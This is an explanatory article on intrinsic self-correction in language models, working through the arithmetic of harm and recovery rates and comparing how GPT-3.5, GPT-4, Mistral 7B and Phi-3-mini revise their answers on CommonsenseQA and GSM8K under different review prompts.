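# Self-correction and model capability: how GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral and Phi-3 revise their answers

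## The question, the four models and how answer changes are counted

In intrinsic self-correction, a large language model reviews the answer it has just given and may change it, without receiving any new information. A large language model is a program that writes text one word or word fragment at a time, each depending on everything before it. Its review may correct an error or replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) defined the term in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* to separate this case from procedures that use outside help, such as a search engine, a calculator, program output, or comments from a person or another model. They considered the distinction important because good outside feedback is often unavailable in practice.

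Developers can add such a review to almost any system with one extra instruction, so its average effect matters in practice. Published results disagree about that effect, possibly because it depends on how capable the model is. The models in the experiments ranged from one small enough to run on a phone to the strongest commercial systems of their time. One hypothesis is that stronger models change fewer of their correct answers to wrong ones. Another is that weaker models lose accuracy when they review their own answers. Either can be true without the other. The reasoning behind both is that judging an answer draws on much the same knowledge as producing one, so a model that makes many mistakes in its answers should also make many in its reviews.

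### A review, step by step

Huang and colleagues ran each review in three steps. They asked the model the question and recorded its initial answer. They then sent a review prompt instructing the model to check that answer. Finally, they asked the model to answer again in light of its check, which gave the revised answer.

One example is a word problem about a birthday party. Christina invites 16 friends and expects a quarter of them not to come, so she needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, at $2 a bag. The correct answer is 12 bags, or $24. GPT-3.5 counted the absentees twice, first subtracting four guests to get 12 and then multiplying by 0.75, and answered 9 bags, or $18. When given the prompt "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer," it applied the 0.75 only once and changed its answer to $24.

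The same review prompt led GPT-3.5 to replace a correct answer with a wrong one on a multiple-choice question about what results from a fencing thrust with a sharp sword towards a person. The model first chose "puncture wound". In its review, it mentioned that regulated matches use blunted swords, and it changed its answer to "competition". In both cases, the prompt asked the model to find problems with its answer without telling it that $18 was wrong or that "puncture wound" was right.

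With oracle feedback, researchers compare the model's answer with the known correct answer and ask for a revision only if the two differ. The model would be asked to revise Christina's $18 but would have no chance to replace the correct answer "puncture wound" with a wrong one. Accuracy therefore cannot fall, and it can rise even if the model cannot judge its own work. For example, if a model starts at 75% on a test with five options per question and picks at random among the four remaining options whenever a wrong answer is sent back, it will correct a quarter of its errors on average and gain 6.25 percentage points. Huang and colleagues also make the more basic objection that someone who already has the answer key has little reason to ask the model.

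They also ask why, in intrinsic self-correction, a model that can produce the correct answer does not do so at the first attempt. Part of the answer is that each word a model writes depends on the text so far, so its output can change when its input includes a worked solution and a critique as well as the question. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues, 2024) compares the benefit of this extra text to that of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The extra text can also make answers worse. Huang and colleagues suggest that a review prompt may bias the model away from an initial answer that was already the best it could give.

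### The four models and the two benchmarks

Liu and colleagues at the University at Buffalo used the same review procedure on four models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Mistral AI's Mistral-7B-Instruct, and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini. Newer models have since superseded all four, so the results describe an older generation of models.

GPT-3.5 is the model family behind the original ChatGPT. OpenAI opened its chat version, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to developers in March 2023, according to the company's July 2023 post *GPT-4 API general availability*. OpenAI has not disclosed its parameter count (the number of adjustable values in the network, the usual measure of a model's size). The company's *GPT-3.5 Turbo* reference page lists prices and a knowledge cutoff of September 2021, but no size. OpenAI serves its models under general names and sometimes changes the version behind a name. Each dated version is called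 a snapshot. Huang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both tested the June 2023 snapshot, gpt-3.5-turbo-0613, which OpenAI shut down on 13 September 2024, according to its *Deprecations* page.

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and made it available to every paying API customer in July. It has not disclosed the model's size either. The name "GPT-4" refers to different models in different papers. Liu and colleagues use it for gpt-4-1106-preview, a November 2023 snapshot also known as GPT-4 Turbo. Huang and colleagues tested that snapshot too, but reported it separately from the "GPT-4" they had used on 29 August 2023.

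OpenAI's shutdown list includes gpt-4-1106-preview twice, once among models that went offline on 26 March 2026 and once among models scheduled to go offline on 23 October. The October group also included the remaining GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 versions. Batista (2026) reported in *Fim de uma era* that gpt-4-0613 and gpt-4-turbo went offline on 23 October. In November, OpenAI no longer listed GPT-3.5 Turbo among the models awaiting shutdown. That list now included GPT-5, which was released in August 2025 and is due to go offline on 11 December 2026.

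Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2023) reported in *Mistral 7B* that their 7-billion-parameter model outperformed Llama 2 13B, an open model nearly twice its size, on every benchmark they tried. They released it under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone download, run and modify it. Versions with "Instruct" in the name were trained further to follow instructions. Mistral AI's *Mistral 7B* model card dates the original release to 27 September 2023. Liu and colleagues used version 0.2, dated 11 December 2023. Mistral AI withdrew that version from its own service on 30 March 2025, with Ministral 3 8B as the replacement.

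Phi-3-mini, released in April 2024, is the smallest of the four models, with 3.8 billion parameters. According to Microsoft's *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024), it was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens (words or word fragments), performs about as well as GPT-3.5 overall, and is small enough to fit on a phone. Microsoft retired the version that Liu and colleagues tested, Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct, from its Foundry cloud platform on 30 August 2025 and suggests Phi-4-mini-instruct instead.

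Mistral 7B and Phi-3-mini are open-weight models, so anyone can download their parameters. Liu and colleagues ran both on their own hardware, and other researchers can still do the same. The OpenAI snapshots are no longer available through the company's standard interface, so researchers cannot use it to repeat that part of the work.

Both papers also use the same two benchmarks. CommonsenseQA is a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, with five options and one correct answer per question. Huang and colleagues used 1,221 of its questions. GSM8K contains grade-school math word problems written by people, each with a single number as its answer. Its test set has 1,319 problems. The fencing question comes from CommonsenseQA and the party problem from GSM8K. Random guessing scores about 20% on CommonsenseQA and close to 0% on GSM8K.

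Size is a poor guide to capability among these models. In Liu and colleagues' runs on CommonsenseQA, Mistral 7B began more than ten points below Phi-3-mini, despite having nearly twice as many parameters. Phi-3-mini also began slightly above GPT-3.5, at 76.74% compared with 75.92%, but that comparison is incomplete because GPT-3.5's size is unpublished. Initial accuracy on the task is therefore the useful measure of capability, and by this measure a model can be strong on one benchmark and weak on another.

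### Four outcomes and two rates

A question that goes through a review ends in one of four ways.

| Initial answer | Revised answer | Number of correct answers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | unchanged | a GSM8K problem about sheep, on which GPT-3.5 stayed at 260 |
| right | wrong | one fewer | the fencing question |
| wrong | right | one more | the party problem |
| wrong | wrong | unchanged | the model keeps its error or replaces it with another |

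Initial accuracy, a, is the share of questions the model answers correctly before the review. The harm rate, H, is the share of initially correct answers that become wrong. The recovery rate, R, is the share of initially wrong answers that become correct. (The names follow *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026); some papers report 1 − H as "Confidence Level" and R as "Critique Score".) Because the two rates have different denominators, a harm rate of 3% and a recovery rate of 30% do not mean that the model repairs ten answers for each one it spoils. It may have far more correct answers to spoil than errors to repair.

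The effect on accuracy follows from counting. Out of N questions the model initially gets aN right and (1 − a)N wrong. The review spoils a share H of the right answers, which is aNH, and repairs a share R of the wrong ones, which is (1 − a)NR. The other two outcomes leave the number of correct answers where it was. Subtracting the spoiled answers from the repaired ones and dividing by N gives the net change, accuracy after review minus accuracy before it:

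net change = (1 − a)R − aH

Oracle feedback sets H to zero by design, which leaves (1 − a)R, a quantity that cannot be negative.

Suppose several models all have H = 3% and R = 30% under review and differ only in how many questions they get right at the start. On a test of 2,000 questions, the results are as follows.

| Initial accuracy | Answers spoiled | Answers repaired | Net change in points | R/H needed to break even |
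|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 | 300 | +13.5 | 1 |
| 75% | 45 | 150 | +5.25 | 3 |
| 90% | 54 | 60 | +0.3 | 9 |
| 95% | 57 | 30 | −1.35 | 19 |

The model that starts at 95% has 1,900 correct answers it could change to wrong ones and only 100 errors it could fix. Because of this base-rate effect, it loses accuracy while the model that starts at 50% gains 13.5 points, even though both fix errors and abandon correct answers at the same rates.

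Setting the net change to zero gives the break-even condition in the last column:

R/H = a/(1 − a)

The right-hand side is the odds that an initial answer is correct. At 50% initial accuracy the odds are even, so a model gains whenever its recovery rate exceeds its harm rate. At 95%, the recovery rate must be 19 times the harm rate to keep accuracy unchanged. A given pair of rates breaks even at an initial accuracy of R/(R + H), which is 90.9% for a recovery rate of 30% and a harm rate of 3%.

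If the review were repeated and both rates stayed the same, accuracy would move towards that same figure, 90.9%, whether it started above or below it. A model at 50% would rise to 63.5% after one review and 72.5% after two, and a model at 95% would fall to 93.7% and then 92.7%. A real model's rates may change between rounds, since the errors that survive one review may well be harder to repair in the next, but the example shows that a strong model can keep losing accuracy over several rounds even if its harm rate is low.

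### What the arithmetic means for the two hypotheses

Stronger models could have a lower harm rate and still lose accuracy when they revise, while weaker models gain it. Suppose a weak model has an initial accuracy of 50%, a harm rate of 20% and a recovery rate of 30%, while the strong model stays at 95%, 3% and 30%. The weak model changes correct answers to wrong ones at more than six times the strong model's rate, but its accuracy rises by 5 percentage points while the strong model's falls by 1.35. An experimenter who looked only at accuracy might conclude that the weak model was better at reviewing its answers.

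Weak models can also lose accuracy if their reviews are poor enough. In the extreme case, a review changes answers at random, which Liu and colleagues analyse in a proof about random errors. Suppose each question has k options and the review changes a share h of all answers, each to one of the other options at random. Every correct answer that changes becomes wrong, so H = h. A wrong answer that changes has k − 1 options to move to, one of which is correct, so R = h/(k − 1). Putting these rates into the break-even condition gives a = 1/k, the accuracy of pure guessing. Any model that does better than guessing therefore loses accuracy from random changes, and more accurate models lose more. With five options and 10% of answers changed, a model at 50% accuracy loses 3.75 percentage points and a model at 75% loses about 6.9.

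Net change depends on both the share of correct answers a model spoils (the harm rate) and the share of errors it repairs, so different kinds of review can produce the same net change. A model whose accuracy stays at 75% may have kept every answer, or it may have spoiled 10% of its correct answers and repaired 30% of its errors. These are very different systems for a user who cares about individual answers. Testing whether stronger models spoil fewer answers requires the harm rate or the counts from which to calculate it.

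Those counts can be small where the models are strongest. Huang et al. and Liu et al. both limited some of their GPT-4 tests to 200 questions to save money. A model that initially answers 95% of 200 questions correctly makes ten errors, so correcting one more of them raises the recovery rate by ten percentage points.

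## The 2023 experiment that found accuracy falling after self-review

By autumn 2023, several papers had reported that language models reason better after reviewing their own answers. *Language Models Can Solve Computer Tasks*, by Geunwoo Kim, Pierre Baldi and Stephen McAleer, reported gains of about 7 percentage points on GSM8K and 15 on CommonsenseQA, and *Reflexion*, by Noah Shinn and colleagues, reported a gain on HotpotQA. Huang and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, repeated these experiments with much the same prompts. They found gains only when they used the known correct answers to decide which answers the model should revise. When the model reviewed every answer, its accuracy fell.

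The October 2023 version of their paper covered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A March 2024 version added GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2-70B, an open-weight model from Meta with 70 billion parameters.

### Gains that came from the answer key

Both earlier papers had used oracle feedback. To reproduce it, Huang and colleagues allowed up to two reviews per question and stopped as soon as the answer was correct. HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one document, but the models had to answer from memory, without the documents. An answer counted only if it matched the expected one exactly. The results, in percent correct, were as follows.

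| Benchmark | GPT-3.5, initial | GPT-3.5, oracle | GPT-4, initial | GPT-4, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 95.5 | 97.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 82.0 | 85.5 |
| HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 49.0 | 59.0 |

Accuracy cannot fall in this setting, so some of the gain may not come from the model. Huang and colleagues calculated what random guessing would achieve on CommonsenseQA with the same answer key. A first guess among the four remaining options corrects a quarter of the errors on average, and a second guess among three corrects a third of the rest. Two rounds therefore correct half of all errors, and four rounds correct all of them.

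Two rounds of guessing would raise GPT-3.5's initial accuracy to 87.9%, slightly below the 89.7% it achieved by reviewing its answers. Guessing would raise GPT-4's initial accuracy to 91.0%, 5.5 points higher than GPT-4 achieved through review. Guessing corrects 50% of the initial errors, while GPT-3.5 corrected about 57% and GPT-4 only 19%, or 7 of the 36 wrong answers in its sample of 200 questions.

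The guesser has an advantage over a model, which can give the same wrong answer again, because it always changes a wrong answer and never returns to an option it has already tried. GPT-4 probably repeated wrong answers often, since it repaired so few errors on a test with only five options. It did better on GSM8K, where it repaired 4 of its 9 errors (44%) and GPT-3.5 repaired 35% of its own.

Huang and colleagues accept oracle feedback when a program can check the answer, as when software tests show whether code works. But they criticize some papers for mentioning their use of correct answers only in less prominent sections, which gave readers the impression that the models had found their errors unaided.

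### Results without the answer key

The main experiment used the same procedure without the answer key, so the models reviewed correct answers as well as wrong ones. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after one review.

| Model | CommonsenseQA, before | after | net change | GSM8K, before | after | net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.8 | 38.1 | −37.7 | 75.9 | 75.1 | −0.8 |
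| GPT-4 | 82.0 | 79.5 | −2.5 | 95.5 | 91.5 | −4.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 84.0 | 81.5 | −2.5 | 91.5 | 88.0 | −3.5 |
| Llama-2-70B | 64.0 | 37.5 | −26.5 | 62.0 | 43.5 | −18.5 |

All four models lost accuracy on both benchmarks, but their ranking by size of loss depended on the task. On CommonsenseQA, GPT-4 lost 2.5 points, while GPT-3.5 lost half of its initial accuracy. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 lost the least of the four, and GPT-4 lost five times as much. Llama-2, which had the lowest initial accuracy on both benchmarks, had large losses on both.

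GPT-3.5's results are the hardest to reconcile with a simple link between capability and self-correction. Its initial accuracy was almost the same on the two benchmarks, 75.8% and 75.9%, but it fell by 37.7 points on one and 0.8 on the other after self-review. Initial accuracy cannot explain that difference, so it must come from something about the task or how the review prompt works on it.

Huang and colleagues also tested the four models under different conditions. GPT-3.5 answered the full test sets, while the others answered random samples of 200 questions per benchmark, so GPT-4's drop on GSM8K is a net loss of eight correct answers. The researchers set the temperature to 1 for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but for GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 they set it to 0 and used a different default review prompt. The fairest comparisons are therefore between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and between GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2.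 In both pairs, the stronger model lost far less accuracy on CommonsenseQA. On GSM8K, GPT-4 lost more than GPT-3.5, but GPT-4-Turbo lost much less than Llama-2.

Temperature alone can change the result. When Liu and colleagues later used Huang and colleagues' prompt with their GPT-4 snapshot on CommonsenseQA, self-review left accuracy at 81% at temperature 0 but lowered it from 85% to 79% at temperature 1. A difference between GPT-3.5 at temperature 1 and GPT-4-Turbo at 0 could therefore come from the temperature rather than the model.

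A second review recovered little of the lost accuracy. On CommonsenseQA, GPT-3.5 rose from 38.1% to 41.8%, still 34 points below its starting accuracy, and GPT-4 rose from 79.5% to 80.0%. On GSM8K, both models kept falling, GPT-3.5 to 74.7% and GPT-4 to 89.0%, which brought GPT-4's total loss to 6.5 points. On HotpotQA, GPT-3.5 fell from 26% to 25% after the first review and stayed there after the second. GPT-4 remained at 49% after one review and dropped to 43% after two, but the test had only 100 questions, so the drop amounts to six answers.

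### Which answers changed

After two reviews, GPT-3.5 had kept its initial answer on 74.7% of the GSM8K problems. Its accuracy at that point was also 74.7%, by coincidence. It changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones.

In one of the cases where self-review made a correct answer wrong, GPT-3.5 had to calculate how much a man called Terry spends on yogurt over 30 days if he eats two a day and buys them at four for $5. It first answered correctly that he spends $2.50 a day, or $75 in total. In its review it again found that he spends $2.50 a day, but it multiplied this by 15, the number of four-packs he needs, instead of by 30 days, and changed its answer to $37.50.

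GPT-3.5 changed its answers more often on CommonsenseQA than on GSM8K. Huang and colleagues attribute this to CommonsenseQA's wrong options, which are often somewhat related to the question. A model told to find problems with its answer can easily argue for another option, as GPT-3.5 did when it replaced "puncture wound" with "competition". A GSM8K problem lists no alternatives, so the model can change its answer only by producing a different calculation. This would explain why GPT-3.5 was stable on GSM8K and unstable on CommonsenseQA, despite having the same initial accuracy on both.

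Accuracy before and after a review limits the possible harm rate but does not determine it. The number of correct answers a model made wrong equals its net loss of correct answers plus the number of errors it fixed, so it is at least the net loss. The oracle results indicate how many errors the model could have fixed. Those runs allowed up to two reviews, so a single review should not have fixed more, apart from random variation between runs. The following estimates for one review combine both sets of results.

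| Benchmark and model | Net loss, in points | Highest likely gain from repairs, in points | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, GPT-3.5 | 37.7 | 13.9 | 50–68% |
| CommonsenseQA, GPT-4 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3–7% |
| GSM8K, GPT-3.5 | 0.8 | 8.4 | 1–12% |
| GSM8K, GPT-4 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 4–6% |

On CommonsenseQA, GPT-3.5 changed at least half of its correct answers to incorrect ones, while GPT-4 changed only a small share. This supports the hypothesis that stronger models are less likely to abandon correct answers.

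On GSM8K, the ranges of possible harm rates for the two models overlap, so GPT-4's larger loss does not show that it was the worse reviewer. If GPT-3.5 repaired a quarter of its errors in one review, it gained 6 points. To end 0.8 points down, it must also have spoiled correct answers worth 6.8 points, a harm rate of 9%, which is above the top of GPT-4's range. GPT-4 made only nine errors in 200 problems, so repairs could have added at most 4.5 points to offset the answers it spoiled. This base-rate effect alone could have made GPT-4's loss larger than GPT-3.5's.

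### Confidence or resistance to the prompt

GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo kept their initial answers more often than GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 did. Huang and colleagues suggest this may be because the stronger models were more confident in those answers or because the review prompt influenced them less.

What a developer should do depends on why GPT-3.5 changed its answers. If the cause was low confidence in the original answers, a better-worded review prompt would help little, and the changes might help identify unreliable answers. If the cause was a prompt that implied the answers were wrong, a more neutral prompt could prevent much of the drop in accuracy.

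The experiment cannot separate these explanations because both predict fewer changed answers, and it measured nothing else that would distinguish them. The oracle results do not help either, because GPT-4's low repair rate on CommonsenseQA suggests that it kept many wrong answers, which misplaced confidence or insensitivity to the prompt could equally explain.

Researchers could test this by asking each question many times without a review and using the share of identical answers as a measure of confidence. They could then compare how often GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed answers they had given with equal consistency. If GPT-3.5 changed no more of these than GPT-4 did, confidence would explain the difference. If it still changed more, the prompt would be the more likely cause.

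The prompt's wording, which asked for problems, may have influenced GPT-3.5. In the problem about sheep, its initial answer of 260 was correct, but it began its review by apologizing for a mistake before it had checked anything. It then repeated the same calculation, found no problem and kept the answer. This single example cannot show how often the wording led to a wrong revision.

Versions of GPT-3.5 also differed in how they reviewed their answers. Huang and colleagues chose the June 2023 snapshot because an earlier one, gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, almost always labeled its initial answer correct, particularly with the prompt from Kim, Baldi and McAleer. Yet the two were about equally accurate on GSM8K without a review, with the earlier snapshot scoring 76.7% in a separate experiment and the June one 75.9%. Models of similar capability can thus differ greatly in how readily they change their answers,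 so GPT-4's steadiness may come from how OpenAI trained that version to respond to criticism rather than from its greater capability. Had Huang and colleagues used the earlier snapshot, they would probably have reported a much smaller loss for "GPT-3.5" on CommonsenseQA.

### Other review prompts

Huang and colleagues tested whether a badly chosen prompt had caused the decline. They tried two alternatives to their default prompt with GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, where initial accuracy was 75.9%.

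| Review prompt | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Find problems with the previous answer (default) | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| Determine whether the answer is correct and, if it is wrong, find the problems | 75.5 | 75.4 |
| Verify whether the answer is correct and explain | 75.4 | 74.4 |

No prompt improved accuracy, and the differences between prompts are too small to show which was best. When Huang and colleagues ran the earlier GPT-3.5 snapshot nine times on GSM8K without any review, the standard deviation of its accuracy was 0.91 points, more than the gap between any two of these prompts after one review.

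GSM8K is also the benchmark where GPT-3.5 had the least accuracy to lose. These results don't show whether a more neutral prompt would have prevented the collapse in GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonsenseQA. Liu and colleagues later argued that the default prompt was biased.

Huang and colleagues also tested several review prompts with GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2. Accuracy fell with every prompt, so the decline is not specific to the instruction to find problems. The size of the decline varied with the wording, so a ranking of models by how much accuracy they lose may change with the prompt.

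Huang and colleagues accept that someone could find a prompt that raises accuracy on a particular benchmark. They argue that this would no longer be intrinsic self-correction, because the search would rely on human feedback or on examples with known answers. The same effort might also improve the initial prompt and make a review unnecessary. This is a good argument against tuning a prompt until the score goes up, but a less convincing defence of the default review prompt. The researchers had to choose some wording, and a developer can decide to avoid the phrase "find problems" without looking at any test results.

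A review prompt can also make self-correction look better than it is by including an instruction that the initial prompt lacked. This happened in a writing task from an earlier paper by Aman Madaan and colleagues, in which a model had to write sentences containing 20 to 30 given words. The initial prompt did not clearly say that every word had to appear, but the review prompt asked which words were missing. When Huang and colleagues repeated the task with GPT-3.5, the share of words included rose from 53.0% to 61.1% after review. When they changed the initial prompt to tell the model to use all the words, it included 81.8% of them at the first attempt, and the review lowered this to 75.1%.

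### The cost of a review and the case for voting

One review takes three calls to the model, and two reviews take five. Those calls could instead be used for self-consistency, which generates several independent answers and takes the most common one as final. In tests of the March 2023 GPT-3.5 snapshot on GSM8K, Huang and colleagues found that a vote among three answers raised accuracy from 76.7% to 82.5%, and a vote among nine raised it to 88.2%. They also tested a debate in which three copies of the model read and criticised one another's answers. With nine responses, the debate reached 83.0%, about five points below the vote among nine answers.

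These results complicate the paper's explanation that the review prompt leads a model away from an initial answer that was already its best. That explanation assumes a well-trained model and a good initial prompt, but even then, an initial answer at temperature 1 is one random sample from the many the model could give. Voting succeeded because the correct answer was often the most common one, even when a particular sample was wrong. GPT-3.5 could therefore have improved on its initial answers without outside help, but its reviews did not do so.

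## GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral and Phi-3 under the same three review prompts

In June 2024 Liu and colleagues disputed the conclusion that language models cannot correct their own reasoning. They blamed the earlier experiment's loss of accuracy on a review prompt that told models to find problems and on a temperature above zero. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses words, and at zero the model always picks the most likely one. They argued that with a neutral prompt and a temperature of zero, self-correction "universally" improves accuracy.

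The first version of the paper tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral 7B and Phi-3-mini. A later version replaced Phi-3 with Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta. On CommonsenseQA, GPT-3.5, Mistral and Phi-3 answered all 1,221 questions, while GPT-4 answered only the first 200.

### The wording of the prompts

Every model received the same initial prompt, which Liu and colleagues took from Huang and colleagues. Only the review prompt and the prompt for the revised answer differed.

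| Prompt set | Review prompt | Prompt for the revised answer |
|---|---|---|
| Find problems | "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer." | "Based on the problems you found, improve your answer." |
| Balanced | Asks whether the question and answer pair is correct and, if not, where the logic goes wrong | "Based on the responses above, answer the original question." |
| Neutral | Asks whether the response "provides the most appropriate answer to the question", with reasons | Same as the balanced set |

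Huang and colleagues used the first set by default for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Liu and colleagues consider it biased because it presupposes an error. The balanced set allows for the answer being right or wrong. Liu and colleagues suspected that even the words "correct" and "incorrect" might influence a model, so they removed both from the neutral set.

The balanced and neutral sets share their final prompt, so a difference between them must come from the review prompt. The find-problems set differs from the other two in both prompts, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the review prompt and the final prompt. Its final prompt tells the model to improve its answer even if the review found nothing wrong.

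### Results on CommonsenseQA

The table gives the number of correct answers at temperature 0, calculated from the paper's percentages, with the net change in brackets.

| Model | Questions | Initially correct | After "find problems" | After the neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 1,221 | 806 | 816 (+10) | 814 (+8) |
| GPT-3.5 | 1,221 | 927 | 810 (−117) | 928 (+1) |
| Phi-3-mini | 1,221 | 937 | 927 (−10) | 940 (+3) |
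| GPT-4 | 200 | 162 | 162 (0) | 169 (+7) |

Under the find-problems prompt, the number of correct answers a model lost did not follow its capability. The initial scores of GPT-3.5 and Phi-3 differed by only ten questions, but GPT-3.5 lost 117 correct answers and Phi-3 lost 10. Llama-3.1, in the later version, began with 918 correct answers, nine fewer than GPT-3.5, and lost 153. Mistral had the lowest initial accuracy and was the only model to gain.

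GPT-3.5 lost 9.6 percentage points, while Huang and colleagues reported a loss of 37.7 points for the same prompt and snapshot. Huang and colleagues used a higher temperature, but that explains little of the gap, because GPT-3.5 lost only 8.8 points when Liu and colleagues ran the prompt at temperature 1.

All four models improved under the neutral prompt, but GPT-3.5 gained only one correct answer in 1,221 questions, far less than its results varied between runs. With the find-problems prompt, its correct answers fell from 924 to 831 in a separate temperature-0 run reported in an appendix, a loss of 93 compared with 117 in the other run.

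### Which answers changed

An appendix in the later version gives the number of answers that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Mistral changed on each benchmark. GPT-3.5 and Mistral answered all 1,319 GSM8K problems, and GPT-4 answered 200. The harm and recovery rates below are calculated from these counts.

| Benchmark and model | Prompt | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong | Harm rate | Recovery rate |
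|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, GPT-3.5 | Find problems | 149 | 32 | 43 | 16.1% | 10.9% |
| | Balanced | 57 | 16 | 39 | 6.1% | 5.4% |
| | Neutral | 11 | 12 | 17 | 1.2% | 4.1% |
| CommonsenseQA, GPT-4 | Find problems | 16 | 16 | 2 | 9.9% | 42.1% |
| | Balanced | 1 | 8 | 2 | 0.6% | 21.1% |
| | Neutral | 0 | 7 | 2 | 0% | 18.4% |
| CommonsenseQA, Mistral | Find problems | 31 | 41 | 44 | 3.8% | 9.9% |
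| | Balanced | 1 | 9 | 16 | 0.1% | 2.2% |
| | Neutral | 3 | 11 | 12 | 0.4% | 2.7% |
| GSM8K, GPT-3.5 | Find problems | 9 | 17 | 27 | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| | Balanced | 0 | 7 | 8 | 0% | 2.4% |
| | Neutral | 0 | 4 | 8 | 0% | 1.4% |
| GSM8K, GPT-4 | Find problems | 14 | 4 | 4 | 7.4% | 36.4% |
| | Balanced | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5.3% | 45.5% |
| | Neutral | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1.1% | 27.3% |
| GSM8K, Mistral | Find problems | 47 | 51 | 224 | 7.6% | 7.3% |
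| | Balanced | 20 | 29 | 112 | 3.2% | 4.1% |
| | Neutral | 11 | 26 | 107 | 1.8% | 3.7% |

GPT-4's unchanged accuracy on CommonsenseQA under "find problems" hid 32 changes that cancelled out, 16 in each direction.

The neutral prompt led to fewer repairs than the find-problems prompt in all six combinations of model and benchmark, so it did not make any of the three models better at finding errors. It still had the better net result in four of the six, because it reduced the number of spoiled answers even more. The exceptions were Mistral on CommonsenseQA and GPT-3.5 on GSM8K. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 gained eight correct answers with the find-problems prompt and four with the neutral prompt.

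Models may simply tend to agree when asked whether a response is the most appropriate one. Under the neutral prompt, GPT-3.5 left 265 of its 294 wrong answers on CommonsenseQA unchanged, and 283 of 295 on GSM8K. The paper's example of a neutral review uses the problem about Terry's yogurt, where GPT-3.5 had wrongly changed $75 to $37.50 in the earlier experiment. Under the neutral prompt, its review began with "Yes" and confirmed $75. But a model that approved every answer would also have kept $75, and its accuracy would never fall. A small gain under the neutral prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model can judge its own work.

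GPT-4 had by far the highest recovery rate under every prompt on both benchmarks, which suggests that more capable models repair a larger share of their errors. The evidence is thin because GPT-4 had only 38 errors to repair on CommonsenseQA and 11 on GSM8K. More capable models did not consistently have lower harm rates. Under "find problems", Mistral had the lowest harm rate on CommonsenseQA and GPT-3.5 had the lowest on GSM8K, and GPT-4 never had the lowest.

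### Random changes as an explanation for the losses

Liu and colleagues argue that biased prompts do damage by making a model change answers at random. They assume, for simplicity, that a model would keep all its answers under a fair prompt. A biased prompt then makes it change an additional share γ of them. Because the model would otherwise have kept these answers, they reason that the changes are unrelated to whether the answers are right, and treat them as random.

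Since random changes hurt any model that does better than guessing, the prompt lowers its accuracy. With k options per question and an initial accuracy of a, the result is:

net change = −γ × [a − (1 − a)/(k − 1)]

Liu and colleagues apply the argument to both steps of the review. A biased review prompt reverses some of the model's verdicts on its answers, and the revised answers mostly follow the verdicts. A biased final prompt makes the model change some answers directly. The find-problems set has both effects, so the damage should add up.

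The counts show that this argument's assumption of randomness is roughly correct for GPT-3.5. On CommonsenseQA, the model changed 224 answers under "find problems" and 40 under the neutral prompt. The additional 184 changes make γ 15.1%, for which the formula predicts a loss of about 129 correct answers. The actual difference between the prompts was 118. The additional changes affected right and wrong answers about equally, 14.9% of the right ones and 15.6% of the wrong ones. Those made to wrong answers produced the right one 43% of the time, whereas random choice would do so 25% of the time.

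The prediction fails for Mistral and GPT-4. Mistral made 90 more changes under "find problems" than under the neutral prompt and should have ended with 52 fewer correct answers. It ended with two more, because the additional changes affected 14.9% of its wrong answers but only 3.5% of its right ones. GPT-4 made 25 more changes and should have lost 19 correct answers, but lost seven. Both models directed their additional changes at errors to some extent, even though the prompt was biased.

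The argument also implies that a model that keeps its accuracy under a biased prompt must have made few additional changes. Liu and colleagues suggest this for the cases without a loss, and think the models' training may have made them robust or the prompt may not have been biased enough. Their explanation does not fit Mistral on GSM8K. Under "find problems", Mistral changed 322 of its 1,319 answers, more than twice as many as under the neutral prompt, and still gained four correct answers. Random changes would almost never correct an error on GSM8K, because the answer can be any number.

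### Two results for GPT-4

The later version reports that GPT-4's accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell from 84.11% to 73.55% under "find problems", a larger loss than GPT-3.5's. The first version had reported 81% for GPT-4 both before and after. The new percentages correspond to whole numbers of questions out of 1,221, so GPT-4 now appears to have answered the full set.

| GPT-4 on CommonsenseQA | Initially correct | After "find problems" | After the balanced prompt | After the neutral prompt |
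|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 200 questions | 162 | 162 (0) | 169 (+7) | 169 (+7) |
| All 1,221 questions | 1,027 | 898 (−129) | 1,011 (−16) | 1,033 (+6) |

The larger sample probably doesn't explain the difference. If both rows came from the same run, GPT-4 would have lost no correct answers on the first 200 questions and 129 on the remaining 1,021. At the rate for the remaining questions, it should have lost about 25 on the first 200. Something else probably changed between the two runs, such as the model snapshot or how the researchers extracted the answers.

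The 81% at temperature zero is also odd, because Liu and colleagues expected accuracy to be highest there. On the same 200 questions, GPT-4's initial accuracy was between 83% and 86.5% at every higher temperature they tried, from 0.3 to 1.2. The neutral review raised the 81% to 84.5%, about where GPT-4 started at the other temperatures, so the seven-question gain may have made up for an unusually poor set of initial answers. The gain was 3.5 percentage points on the 200 questions and 0.5 on the full set.

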